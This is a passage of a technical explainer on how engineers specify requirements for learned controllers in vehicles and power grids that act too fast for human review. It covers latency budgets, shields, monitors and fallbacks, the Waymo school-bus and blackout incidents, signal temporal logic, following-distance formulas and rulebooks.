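# Specifying and Safeguarding AI Controllers That Act Too Fast for Human Oversight

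## Learned controllers and the loops they run in

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a physical system and sends commands back to it. For most of the history of control engineering, people wrote the rule that turns measurements into commands. In a learned controller, this rule is called the policy, and it comes from training a model, usually a neural network, on data. Learned controllers now drive cars on public roads, and some work in power grids and industrial plants. Many issue several commands a second, and some issue one every few milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to approve each command before it takes effect. People therefore decide beforehand what the controller must and must not do, automatic safeguards enforce those requirements during operation, and engineers collect evidence before release that this arrangement will work. The methods come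 from control engineering, machine learning and formal verification (the mathematical proof of properties of programs and machines), and many are older than the neural networks engineers now apply them to.

### The feedback loop

In cruise control, for example, a sensor measures the car's speed, and a program compares it with the speed the driver set and opens the throttle in proportion to the shortfall. The cycle repeats a fraction of a second later. Nobody has to work out in advance how much throttle a particular hill needs, because each measurement reflects the effect of the last command.

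In symbols, let x be the state of the physical system (position, speed and so on), y the measurement and u the command, with a subscript k counting the cycles. One turn of the loop is then

y_k = h(x_k) + sensor error

u_k = π(y_k)

x_(k+1) = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)

where π is the policy, f is the physics, and w stands for whatever else pushes on the system, such as wind or a change of slope. Engineers can retrain π. They cannot retrain f. Safety is a property of the whole sequence x_0, x_1, x_2 and onwards, which depends on both.

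A network with a good average score can still control a system badly, because its outputs affect its later inputs. Suppose a lane-keeping policy steers slightly too far left. The car drifts, the next camera image comes from a position a little unlike those in the training data, and the network's next output may be worse. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a model's strong benchmark performance does not establish that the system around it behaves correctly or fails safely.

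Loops can also be nested, with a slow outer loop setting a target and a fast inner loop tracking it. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) describes several such layers in the power grid. When a generator fails, the spinning mass of the remaining generators immediately slows the fall in frequency. Primary control stops the fall over the following seconds, secondary control returns the frequency to its nominal value over tens of seconds to minutes, and slower redispatch adjusts how much each plant produces. The layers work at such different speeds that engineers can design each one more or less separately, and human operators generally act in the slower layers.

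### How fast the loops run

The fastest entries come from power electronics. An inverter converts direct current from a battery or solar panel into the grid's alternating current. In *Composite Control of Grid-Following Inverters for Stabilizing AI-Induced Fast Power Disturbances* (2026), a simulated 20 kW inverter has a fast time constant of 1.54 ms and a slow one of 17.2 ms. A time constant is roughly the time a system takes to move 63% of the way to its new value after a sudden change. *A Stiffness-Oriented Model Order Reduction Method for Low-Inertia Power Systems* (2023) gives a wider range of 1 to 30 ms for network dynamics and converter controllers, compared with about 10 s for the mechanical parts of conventional generators.

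Protective relays, which detect faults on power lines and tell circuit breakers to open, are nearly as quick. *A Comprehensive Study of the Impact of Inverter-Based Resource (IBR) Modeling* (Wang, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2025) analysed only the first three cycles of the alternating current after a fault, because primary transmission relays decide within that window, which lasts 50 ms on a 60 Hz grid. These inverters and relays run conventional, hand-designed logic, but a learned controller in the same place would have to be as fast.

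The best-documented loop that includes a person is remote assistance, in which someone in an operations centre advises a driverless vehicle when it meets something unusual. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies for the delay on the link between vehicle and assistant, and published their answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The average one-way delays reported ranged from 100 ms to at least 300 ms, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 ms. Aurora and Tesla supplied neither average nor worst-case figures. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the company's median delay as about 150 ms for centres in the United States and 250 ms for those abroad.

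These numbers cover only network delay and exclude the time a person takes to respond. Aurora (2026) told the senator that its trucks must stay safe even when no assistant responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo told the senator that the average time from a vehicle's request until it receives advice, including the human's thinking time, is "a matter of seconds", and that these requests are not meant to help with real-time collision avoidance. About 70 assistants are on duty at any moment for more than 3,000 vehicles.

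| Loop or person | Typical time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter control | 1 to 30 ms (time constants) | *A Stiffness-Oriented Model Order Reduction Method for Low-Inertia Power Systems* |
| Transmission relay | decision within 50 ms at 60 Hz | Wang, Pinheiro and colleagues |
| Vehicle steering and braking | a new command every 10 to 100 ms | rule of thumb |
| Process control in a plant | a new command every 0.1 s to several seconds | rule of thumb |
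| Primary frequency control | seconds | Dall'Anese and colleagues |
| Remote assistant, network only | 100 to 300 ms or more, one way | Office of Senator Edward J. Markey |
| Remote assistant, advice delivered | seconds | Waymo's letter |
| Secondary frequency control | tens of seconds to minutes | Dall'Anese and colleagues |
| Control-room operator | minutes, from alarm to completed action | rule of thumb |

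The rules of thumb are order-of-magnitude estimates, and some products and plants will fall outside them. The times in the table may also differ from the time an operator has to intervene. For example, a chemical reactor whose controller updates every second may take an hour to overheat, which gives an operator plenty of time to step in.

Human advice that comes too late to correct any single command can still cause harm, because it can change what the fast loop does next. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation involving a Waymo vehicle that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the vehicle incorrect information. The investigation casts doubt on what the companies told the senator, which was that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

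### What kinds of model sit in the loop

Some policies are tiny by modern AI standards. A network that takes two measurements, passes them through two hidden layers of 64 units each and returns one braking command has 4,417 adjustable numbers. An inexpensive processor can evaluate it in well under a millisecond. Researchers like such networks partly because they are small enough to prove things about. Zheng and colleagues cite work that verified controllers trained by trial and error, including one for advanced emergency braking. These are research results, and the proofs concern a network joined to a mathematical model of the vehicle.

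A second kind of model predicts what will happen if the controller takes a given action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys these "world models" and distinguishes two ways of using them to choose actions. In planning, a planner tests candidate actions on the model at every cycle and picks one. In learning from imagination, developers train a policy on trajectories that the model generates. The deployed policy may no longer use the model, but it can keep the model's biases. Planning is particularly prone to choosing actions whose outcomes the model overrates, because it searches for the best predicted outcome. The survey includes DayDreamer, also a research system, which applied world models to physical robots.

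Large learned systems have gone furthest into daily use in road vehicles. Their designs range from modular to end-to-end. In a modular design, networks recognise objects and predict their movement, and separate software plans the path. In an end-to-end design, a network turns camera images into a path or directly into steering and braking, and Tesla has publicly described its driving software this way. Waymo reports 127 million fully autonomous miles in its letter, but describes the driving system only as redundant compute, sensors and software, so it is unclear from the letter how much of the processing between sensor and brake is done by a trained network.

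The newest candidates are foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, some of which take in images and language and output robot actions. In a research agenda, Zheng and colleagues report that vehicles and drones increasingly include these models. They recommend using them to help with perception and planning, but not to command the machine directly.

### A car and a stationary obstacle

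Later calculations use the example of a car travelling at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its guaranteed braking is b = 6 m/s², meaning that the brakes, tyres and road will deliver at least this deceleration in all conditions for which engineers approved the car. A learned controller issues a command every 0.1 s, so at this speed the car covers 2 m between commands.

Under constant braking the speed after t seconds is v − bt, and the car stops at t = v/b = 3.33 s. The distance it has covered by then is

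v·t − ½b·t² = v²/b − v²/(2b) = v²/(2b) = 400/12 = 33.3 m.

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the same car needs 75 m at 30 m/s. If a wet road cuts the guaranteed braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m at 20 m/s. The formula assumes a straight, level road, exact measurements and brakes that reach full force at once. Real brakes take time to build up force, so a real calculation has to include the extra distance this delay adds.

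### A reward is not a specification

Developers often train policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves the policy by trial and error. Each step receives a reward, a number that is high when things go well. The program searches for the policy with the largest expected total reward, E[r_1 + γr_2 + γ²r_3 + …], where γ is a number just below 1 that makes later steps count a little less.

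A specification states required and forbidden behaviour precisely enough that someone could check it against a record of what happened. For the car, one line of the specification might require the gap to the obstacle to be greater than zero at every step.

Suppose the developers try to express that line as a reward, with one point for each second saved on a trip and minus 1,000 for a collision. A hasty policy saves 5 seconds per trip compared with a careful one and collides once in 1,000 trips. On average it gains 5 points per trip and loses 1, so training pushes the controller toward it. If the developers raise the penalty to 10,000, the hasty policy loses 10 points per trip for the 5 it gains. But a policy that saves the same time and collides once in 10,000 trips loses only 1 point per trip, so it is again 4 points ahead. Enough time saved can outweigh any finite penalty. Under the specification,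 a trip with a collision is a violation no matter how much time the other trips saved.

Deriving the reward from the specification often helps, but a policy that scored well in the situations it met during training may still fail in others. The same is true of policies trained to imitate human drivers, which are scored on how closely they match the recorded driving.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a model trained to keep only what predicts reward can discard information the controller needs to choose a safe action. Two situations may look the same for predicting reward but differ in that information.

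A specification has to include the required behaviour as well as the safety limits. If it only requires a car to keep its gap to other vehicles above zero, a car that never leaves the garage satisfies it.

### Four safeguards

Engineers can surround a learned controller with components that do not rely on the controller being correct. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority, meaning that the learned controller proposes commands but can carry them out only under certain conditions. The diagram shows one arrangement, though many systems have only some of the components shown.

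```
+---------------------------- measurements <---------------------------+
|                                                                      |
+--> learned controller --> shield or filter --+                       |
|                                              v                       |
+--> fallback controller ------------------> switch --> actuators --> car
|                                              ^
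+--> runtime monitor ------ trip signal -------+
```

A runtime monitor checks, during operation, whether the system is violating its specification or is about to. It raises an alarm or trips a switch but does not itself correct the system's behavior. It must also measure something that reveals a problem early enough to act on. For example, a monitor that compares the remaining gap to an obstacle with the stopping distance can warn while there is still time to stop, whereas one that detects contact warns too late to prevent the collision.

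A shield blocks or replaces commands that could lead to a violation. Engineers usually compute it in advance for a simplified model with finitely many states, so it resembles a table of permitted actions. Suppose the car is 34 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and can coast, brake at 3 m/s² or brake at 6 m/s². After 0.1 s of coasting or braking at 3 m/s², braking at 6 m/s² would no longer stop the car in time, so the shield permits only braking at 6 m/s² now.

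A safety filter does a similar job for commands that vary continuously, changing them as little as possible. In the same situation, if the policy commands no braking, the filter instead applies about 4 m/s² of braking for the next tenth of a second, just enough to keep a full stop possible.

A fallback controller is a simpler, better-understood controller that takes over when the learned one can no longer be trusted. For the car, it could be a fixed rule to stay in the lane and brake at 6 m/s². The design gives up comfort and progress for behaviour that engineers can analyse. It works only if the switch happens early enough. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the obstacle is 30 m away when braking starts, the car still hits it at about 6.3 m/s.

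## Working out where human review comes too late

Whether a person can prevent a harm depends on how much time the hazard leaves and how long it takes the person to step in. Engineers can work this out one hazard at a time. They list the ways in which the system could cause harm and estimate the time to harm for each, which runs from the first detectable sign of the hazard to the last moment at which action can prevent the harm. Then they draw up a latency budget, the sum of the delays on the human side:

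T_human = T_detect + T_communicate + T_decide + T_act

T_detect is the time the sensors and software take to detect the sign and raise an alert. T_communicate covers the network delay and any wait for a free operator. T_decide is the time the person takes to understand the situation and choose a response, and T_act is the time the machine takes to carry it out. If the sum of these times exceeds the time to harm, the person can't guard against that hazard, though they may be a good safeguard against a slower one.

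All four delays vary, so the time available has to cover an unusually slow total, not just the average one. If it only just covers the average, the person may act too late about half the time. One cautious method is to set, for each delay, a limit that it exceeds at most once in 1,000 occasions. The total then exceeds the sum of the four limits at most 4 times in 1,000, even if the delays tend to be long together. Whether 4 in 1,000 is acceptable depends on how often the hazard arises and how bad the harm would be.

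### The budget for a braking car

Suppose the car from the earlier example, travelling at 20 m/s, can detect the stationary obstacle from 100 m away. It needs 33.3 m to stop, so it can travel another 66.7 m before it must brake. The time to harm is therefore 66.7/20 = 3.3 s.

| Who decides to brake | Assumed delay | Distance covered before braking | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller, one cycle | 0.1 s | 2 m | 35.3 m |
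| Attentive driver | 1.5 s | 30 m | 63.3 m |
| Remote operator | 10 s | 200 m | 233.3 m |

The attentive driver stops with almost 37 m to spare. If the remote operator controls the braking, the car hits the obstacle after 5 s, while the operator is still looking at the video. The same operator could help a car that has already stopped in front of a closed road, where a wait of 10 s does little harm. A stopped car can still get in other people's way, so the list of hazards should include the harm that waiting causes.

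The same calculation applies outside road traffic. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, for example, grid operators had to switch some reactors (coils that lower the voltage) by hand while the voltage was rising.

### How long drivers take to take over

Most measurements of human delay come from cars that drive themselves under some conditions and alert the driver when they reach their limits. Takeover time usually means the time from this alert to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. One analysis it discusses pooled 520 takeover cases from the literature and found an average takeover time of 2.72 s, with means ranging from 0.69 s to 19.79 s.

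An average take-over time of 2.72 s would fit into the 3.3 s of the braking example, but would leave only about 0.6 s for any other delay. Martens and Zhang (2020) caution in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that their meta-analysis of 129 studies, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, used mean times, so individual drivers could have been much slower. Liang and colleagues add that the distributions typically have a long tail of slow drivers. The meta-analysis also found that the spread of take-over times grows with the mean. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task, and less time when the situation was urgent or the request came as a sound or vibration.

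Individual experiments clearly show the slow tail of takeover times. Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* describes a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton. Drivers in that study faced no emergency, so some of the slow times may reflect a lack of hurry. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, the slowest takeover took about four times as long as the average. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* found that the time drivers needed to regain control after responding varied far more than the time they took to respond.

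| Study | What it measured | Mean (standard deviation) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka Magazine | 26 drivers aged 20 to 52, simulated 70 mph, with and without a distracting task | not given | 1.9 to 25.7 s |
| *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* | request to first active input | 3.98 s (1.85 s) | 1.10 to 16.30 s |
| *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* | initial response, 540 takeovers | 3.12 s (0.62 s) | 1.95 to 5.55 s |
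| Same study | pressing the takeover button to regaining control | 3.89 s (2.81 s) | 0.05 to 21.20 s |

After regaining control, a driver still needs time to avoid the obstacle. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, put 57 people in a simulator at 100 km/h and gave each nine takeovers, varying the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task. The request came 7 s before the car would reach a collision ahead, an interval many earlier experiments had also used. Drivers performed best and felt most comfortable with about 5 to 6 s left after they had regained control. Added to the 2.72 s average from the literature, this makes about 8 s, more than the 7 s they were given. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 s, which would be enough for the average driver but not for the slowest ones in the table.

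Some cars give far less notice. In the real-vehicle tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, one car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 s before leaving the lane, and another 0.47 s before. Hardly any driver could respond in that time, so these requests cannot count as a safeguard against leaving the lane.

### Approval, veto and limits set beforehand

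Even when a person has time to take part, designers have to decide what happens if nobody answers. If each action needs approval, the machine waits until someone gives it. May Mobility told Senator Markey that its remote assistants can suggest or approve driving choices that may take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. Requiring approval suits actions that can safely wait, but every request takes up an operator's time.

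When a person has a veto, the machine goes ahead unless that person stops it. This saves time when the machine is right, but when it is wrong, the person has to notice and intervene before the harm occurs. The whole latency budget therefore applies, and the person has to be watching already, as a driver supervising a partly automated car does. The US National Transportation Safety Board listed limitations of driver-monitoring systems among the safety issues in an investigation that covered Ford's partial automation (NTSB, 2026).

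When a hazard develops too fast for people to intervene, they can set limits beforehand, have automatic safeguards enforce them, and review the records afterwards. This is the only workable form of control in a loop that runs in milliseconds, even where the law requires human oversight, because people cannot react that fast. Review helps prevent the next failure but not the first, so it is a reasonable way to correct small, repeated faults, while severe harms need a limit that works the first time.

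A human reviewer who has enough time can still give a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary details of the school-bus case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car could have stayed where it was, so the failure was the wrong answer and the car's reliance on it.

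Review of earlier incidents had not prevented this one. The local school district had been reporting similar incidents since the start of the school year, federal regulators had opened an evaluation in October 2025, and Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles in December.

### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area, according to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed and waited at the junction for the answer.

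For the first few hours this caused no notable problems. At about 5 p.m. requests began to arrive much faster than usual and the answers took longer. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked faster to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, and in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports more than 1,500 robotaxis, but the figure in the filing is for stops, and one car could stop several times. Waymo notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

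Even so, the stalled cars held up emergency services. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports in *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* that the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. One of the city's 911 dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED.

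In its filing, Waymo attributes the long waits to the number of requests. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Trained networks do part of the driving in these cars, but nothing in Waymo's account suggests that one misread the lights. The problem came from a hand-written rule about when to seek confirmation, combined with a limited number of people to give it.

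### Why a backlog forms

Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and an operator needs 30 s to deal with a request. The average number of operators kept busy is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes:

1 request per car per hour: 1,000 × 1 × 30/3,600 ≈ 8 operators

20 requests per car per hour: 1,000 × 20 × 30/3,600 ≈ 167 operators

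A company with 100 operators on duty would have about 92 of them idle on a normal day. In the outage, all 100 together could answer 12,000 requests an hour while 20,000 came in. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue would stop growing once about 400 of the 1,000 cars were stopped at any moment, each for about two minutes. The average delay on a normal day is therefore a poor guide to the delay in an emergency, when many cars need help for the same reason.

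Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation with real figures because all seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote assistants intervene.

Hiring enough operators for the worst day is expensive, and reducing the number of requests would probably help more. If a single decision to mark the whole area as blacked out cut the rate from 20 requests per car per hour to 2, about 17 operators would be enough.

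Waymo's repair works along these lines. The company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. On the day of the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so that they send fewer confirmation requests. It also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which should let staff respond sooner.

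Fewer requests also mean fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake. In a blackout, police officers direct traffic at some junctions, and driverless cars have to follow their signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars in November 2026, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

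### Planning for the whole fleet

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the company treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system. Smith also speculated that the industry has poor methods for sorting and assigning requests when they outnumber the people available. Poor sorting and assignment can make delays even longer than the staff shortage alone would.

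Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). A blackout is a fairly mild test, since an earthquake could damage roads and phone networks at the same time. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should now demand some proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake. By a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo had improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representative could not say how many people it had added for surges, KQED reports.

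Rules that California adopted in April 2026 require autonomous vehicle companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless vehicles electronically (geofencing), and a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* records that the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. The 30-second requirement comes from a 2024 state law, so it was not simply a reaction to the blackout.

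Geofencing suits the speed at which people work, because an official decides once about an area and the cars carry out that decision without separate approval for each junction. The DMV's announcement also mentions training and licensing standards for remote assistants, but it mentions no deadline for answering a vehicle's request, even though the delay in answering these requests is what grew in San Francisco.

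Waymo had another chance to act across its whole fleet during a flood on 18 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company had tracked the storm and put fewer cars on the road beforehand, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m. One of its cars still blocked traffic at a flooded junction in San Francisco.

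## Writing down how the controller must behave

"Drive carefully near roadworks" is too vague to serve as a limit set beforehand. It leaves open what distance counts as near, what speed counts as careful, and what the car should do if it is already among the cones. To turn such an instruction into a specification, engineers work out which behaviour would be dangerous and attach numbers and deadlines to each requirement. They also decide which requirement takes priority when two conflict, and state the conditions in which the requirements apply.

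### From hazards to constraints

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in unfavourable circumstances, such as a car closing on an obstacle with too little room to stop. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a widely used method for finding hazards. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, draw the control loops, and then examine each command. A command can be dangerous because the controller fails to give it, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time. Analysts can work through these cases for a neural network without knowing how it computes its commands.

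For the brake command of the car in the earlier example, which travels at 20 m/s and can count on 6 m/s² of braking, the analysis might produce these constraints:

| Fault in the brake command | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The car hits the obstacle | If an object blocks the path, the car brakes |
| Given without cause | A following car runs into the back | The car never brakes harder than 3 m/s² on a clear road |
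| Too late | The car cannot stop in time | At 20 m/s, full braking starts before the gap falls to 33.3 m |
| Ended too soon | The car rolls on into the obstacle | Full braking continues until the car has stopped or the path is clear |

The first two constraints are in tension. A controller that brakes for every ambiguous shadow satisfies the first but violates the second, so the specification needs both.

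Each required action also needs a deadline. No finite record can violate the rule "a car in a closed lane leaves it eventually", because the car might still leave later. The deadline depends on how soon harm could occur. A car that enters the closed lane at 20 m/s needs 33.3 m to stop. If workers may be standing 60 m beyond the first cones, the car has 26.7 m, or 1.3 s, before it must begin full braking.

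### Operating conditions and what happens outside them

The 6 m/s² figure holds only in the conditions for which engineers approved the car, so a specification has the form "if the operating conditions hold, the car stays within these limits". Engineers call the approved conditions for a road vehicle its operational design domain, which typically covers road type, speed, weather and light.

Taken literally, such a conditional permits any behavior once the conditions fail, so a car that accelerates into a flood would satisfy it. The specification must also cover that case, for example by requiring the car to reach a minimal risk condition within 30 s of leaving its operating conditions (which stable state is safest depends on where the car is). The car must also be able to tell that the conditions have failed, so a rule limited to dry roads works only if the car can estimate how slippery the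 road is.

Narrowing the operating conditions is often the fastest repair, because it does not require improving the controller. Waymo did this in a 2026 recall over flooded roads. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy.

### Requirements as formulas

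Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced it in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (2004). Its basic statements are inequalities such as gap ≥ 5. Engineers join them with "and", "or", "not" and "implies" (written →), and add operators that carry time bounds, here in seconds:

always[0,60] (gap ≥ 5): at every moment in the next 60 s, the gap is at least 5 m.

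eventually[0,10] (speed = 0): at some moment in the next 10 s, the car is standing still.

stopped until[0,120] released: the car stays stopped until something releases it, which happens within 120 s.

Operators can sit inside one another. The rule for leaving the operating conditions becomes

always (outside → eventually[0,30] safe_stop)

where "outside" is true whenever the operating conditions do not hold. The order of the operators matters. The formula eventually[0,10] always[0,5] (speed = 0) requires the car to stop within 10 s and then stay still for 5 s. With the two operators swapped, it would be enough for the car to touch zero speed now and then while it crept forward.

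Turning a written requirement into a formula exposes gaps in the requirement. For example, to write "stop within 10 s of a fault alert" as a formula, someone has to decide whether a second alert restarts the 10 s countdown.

### Robustness

A yes-or-no answer hides how close a system came to breaking a rule. Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009), defined a number that measures this. Robustness is the margin by which a record satisfies a formula. It is positive when the record satisfies the formula and negative when the record violates it. Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler adapted the idea to signal temporal logic in 2010. The computation starts from the inequalities and works outwards:

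R(gap ≥ 5) at time t = gap(t) − 5

R(not A) = −R(A)

R(A and B) = the smaller of R(A) and R(B)

R(A or B) = the larger of R(A) and R(B)

R(always A) = the smallest value of R(A) in the time window

R(eventually A) = the largest value of R(A) in the time window

Suppose the rule is that the gap is always at least 5 m, and the car records gaps of 12, 9, 6.5 and 8 m. The margins are 7, 4, 1.5 and 3 m. The robustness of an "always" rule is its smallest margin, which here is 1.5 m.

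Engineers can tell from this number how much error would change the verdict. If each reading may be wrong by up to 1 m, the true robustness is still at least 0.5 m, so the car kept the rule. The gap may also have shrunk between readings. If the readings are 1 s apart and the gap can change by up to 5 m/s, it could have fallen to 4.75 m between the readings of 6.5 and 8 m, which would break the rule. With readings every 0.1 s, the gap cannot fall more than 0.25 m below the lower of two neighbouring readings, so the margin of 1.5 m is enough to show that the car kept the rule.

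When a formula mixes units, its robustness depends on how engineers scale them. Suppose the specification also limits speed to 25 m/s and the car reaches 24 m/s. The margins are 1.5 m and 1 m/s, so the car seems closer to breaking the speed limit. If engineers first divide each margin by a typical size, say 10 m and 5 m/s, the results are 0.15 and 0.2, and the car seems closer to violating the gap requirement. The choice of scale is a judgement about which near miss is worse. It matters because testing tools search for situations that push robustness below zero.

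### A safe following distance

A fixed gap of 5 m is a poor rule for moving traffic because the gap a car needs depends on both cars' speeds. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, presents a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The best-known part of these rules is a formula for the distance to keep from the car in front.

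The formula assumes a bad case. The leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The follower keeps accelerating until it responds, and after that it brakes at no less than a stated minimum. The follower needs enough room to stop behind the leader:

d = v_r·τ + ½·a·τ² + (v_r + a·τ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, τ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b_r is the minimum braking the rear car will then apply, and b_f is the maximum braking expected of the front car. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

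With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 3 m/s², follower braking of 4 m/s² and leader braking of 8 m/s²:

- Before responding, the follower covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 10.4 m and reaches 21.5 m/s.
- It then needs 21.5²/(2 × 4) = 57.8 m to stop.
- The leader stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m.
- The safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 m.

The example car can brake at 6 m/s², but the follower commits to only 4 m/s² here so that it does not have to brake at its limit whenever the leader does. Committing to 6 m/s² would cut the distance to 23.9 m. Keeping 4 m/s² but increasing the response time from 0.5 s to 1 s would raise the distance to 62.6 m, because the follower would spend the extra half-second speeding up.

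No controller can prevent another driver from cutting in and shrinking the gap below the safe distance. The rules therefore also require the follower to respond when the gap is too short. After its response time, it must brake at least as hard as the agreed minimum until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If a crash still follows, then under the model, whoever broke the rules is responsible. A car that obeys all the rules may still crash, but it is guaranteed not to be at fault.

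The guarantee also depends on the numbers fed into it. Slopes, curves and slippery surfaces change how hard a car can brake, and a single set of worst-case values would make the required distances impractically long. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, by Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast (2019), therefore proposes dividing the operating conditions into many smaller sets, each with its own values. In its example, if rain cut the follower's braking to 3 m/s² while a leader with better tyres could still brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance would be 62.4 m. A car would then need to identify which set applies, and a mistake could leave it almost 20 m too close. IEEE 2846 (2022) lists the assumptions that models of this kind should state, such as the leader's maximum braking, but does not set the values.

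### Ranking rules that conflict

A car can't always follow every rule; it may have to cross a solid line to get round a fallen tree. Andrea Censi, Konstantin Slutsky and colleagues proposed rulebooks for such cases in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook is a ranked set of rules. Each rule scores a possible course of driving, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. One course is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

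Suppose there is debris in a car's lane on a freeway, and cones close off the next lane. The scores below are invented:

| Rule, highest first | Brake in lane | Swerve between the cones |
|---|---|---|
| Do not endanger people (speed where workers may be, m/s) | 0 | 20 |
| Do not hit objects (impact speed, m/s) | 4 | 0 |
| Stay out of closed lanes (seconds inside) | 0 | 6 |
| Brake gently (m/s² above 3) | 3 | 0 |

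The controller chooses braking because it does better than swerving on the top rule, so the lower rules do not matter. If the developers had left out the top rule, the controller would choose to swerve, because the rule against hitting objects would then come first. The car would enter a work zone at speed to avoid a 4 m/s impact, even though it had detected the cones and had a rule against entering closed lanes.

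Ranking the rules avoids the problem with rewards described earlier, in which enough time saved can outweigh any finite penalty for a crash. However, the smallest violation of a higher rule then outweighs the largest violation of a lower one, so a car might refuse to move because there is a tiny chance of someone stepping out. Developers can reduce this problem by ignoring violations below some threshold, but then they have to justify the threshold.

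Censi and colleagues allow the ranking to be incomplete. A regulator could fix the order of the most important rules and leave companies to settle the rest. If two rules are not ranked against each other, the rulebook might not determine which of two actions is better, and the controller will then choose on some other basis.

Researchers can also compare rankings with what people prefer. In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Bassam Helou, Aditya Dusi and colleagues showed annotators different ways of driving through 92 traffic scenarios and asked which they preferred. A handwritten rulebook predicted the choices reasonably well, though somewhat less accurately than models trained on the data. This supports rulebooks as a readable summary of ordinary driving preferences, but it is weaker evidence about emergencies, where people may not know what they would want.

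### Traffic law as formulas

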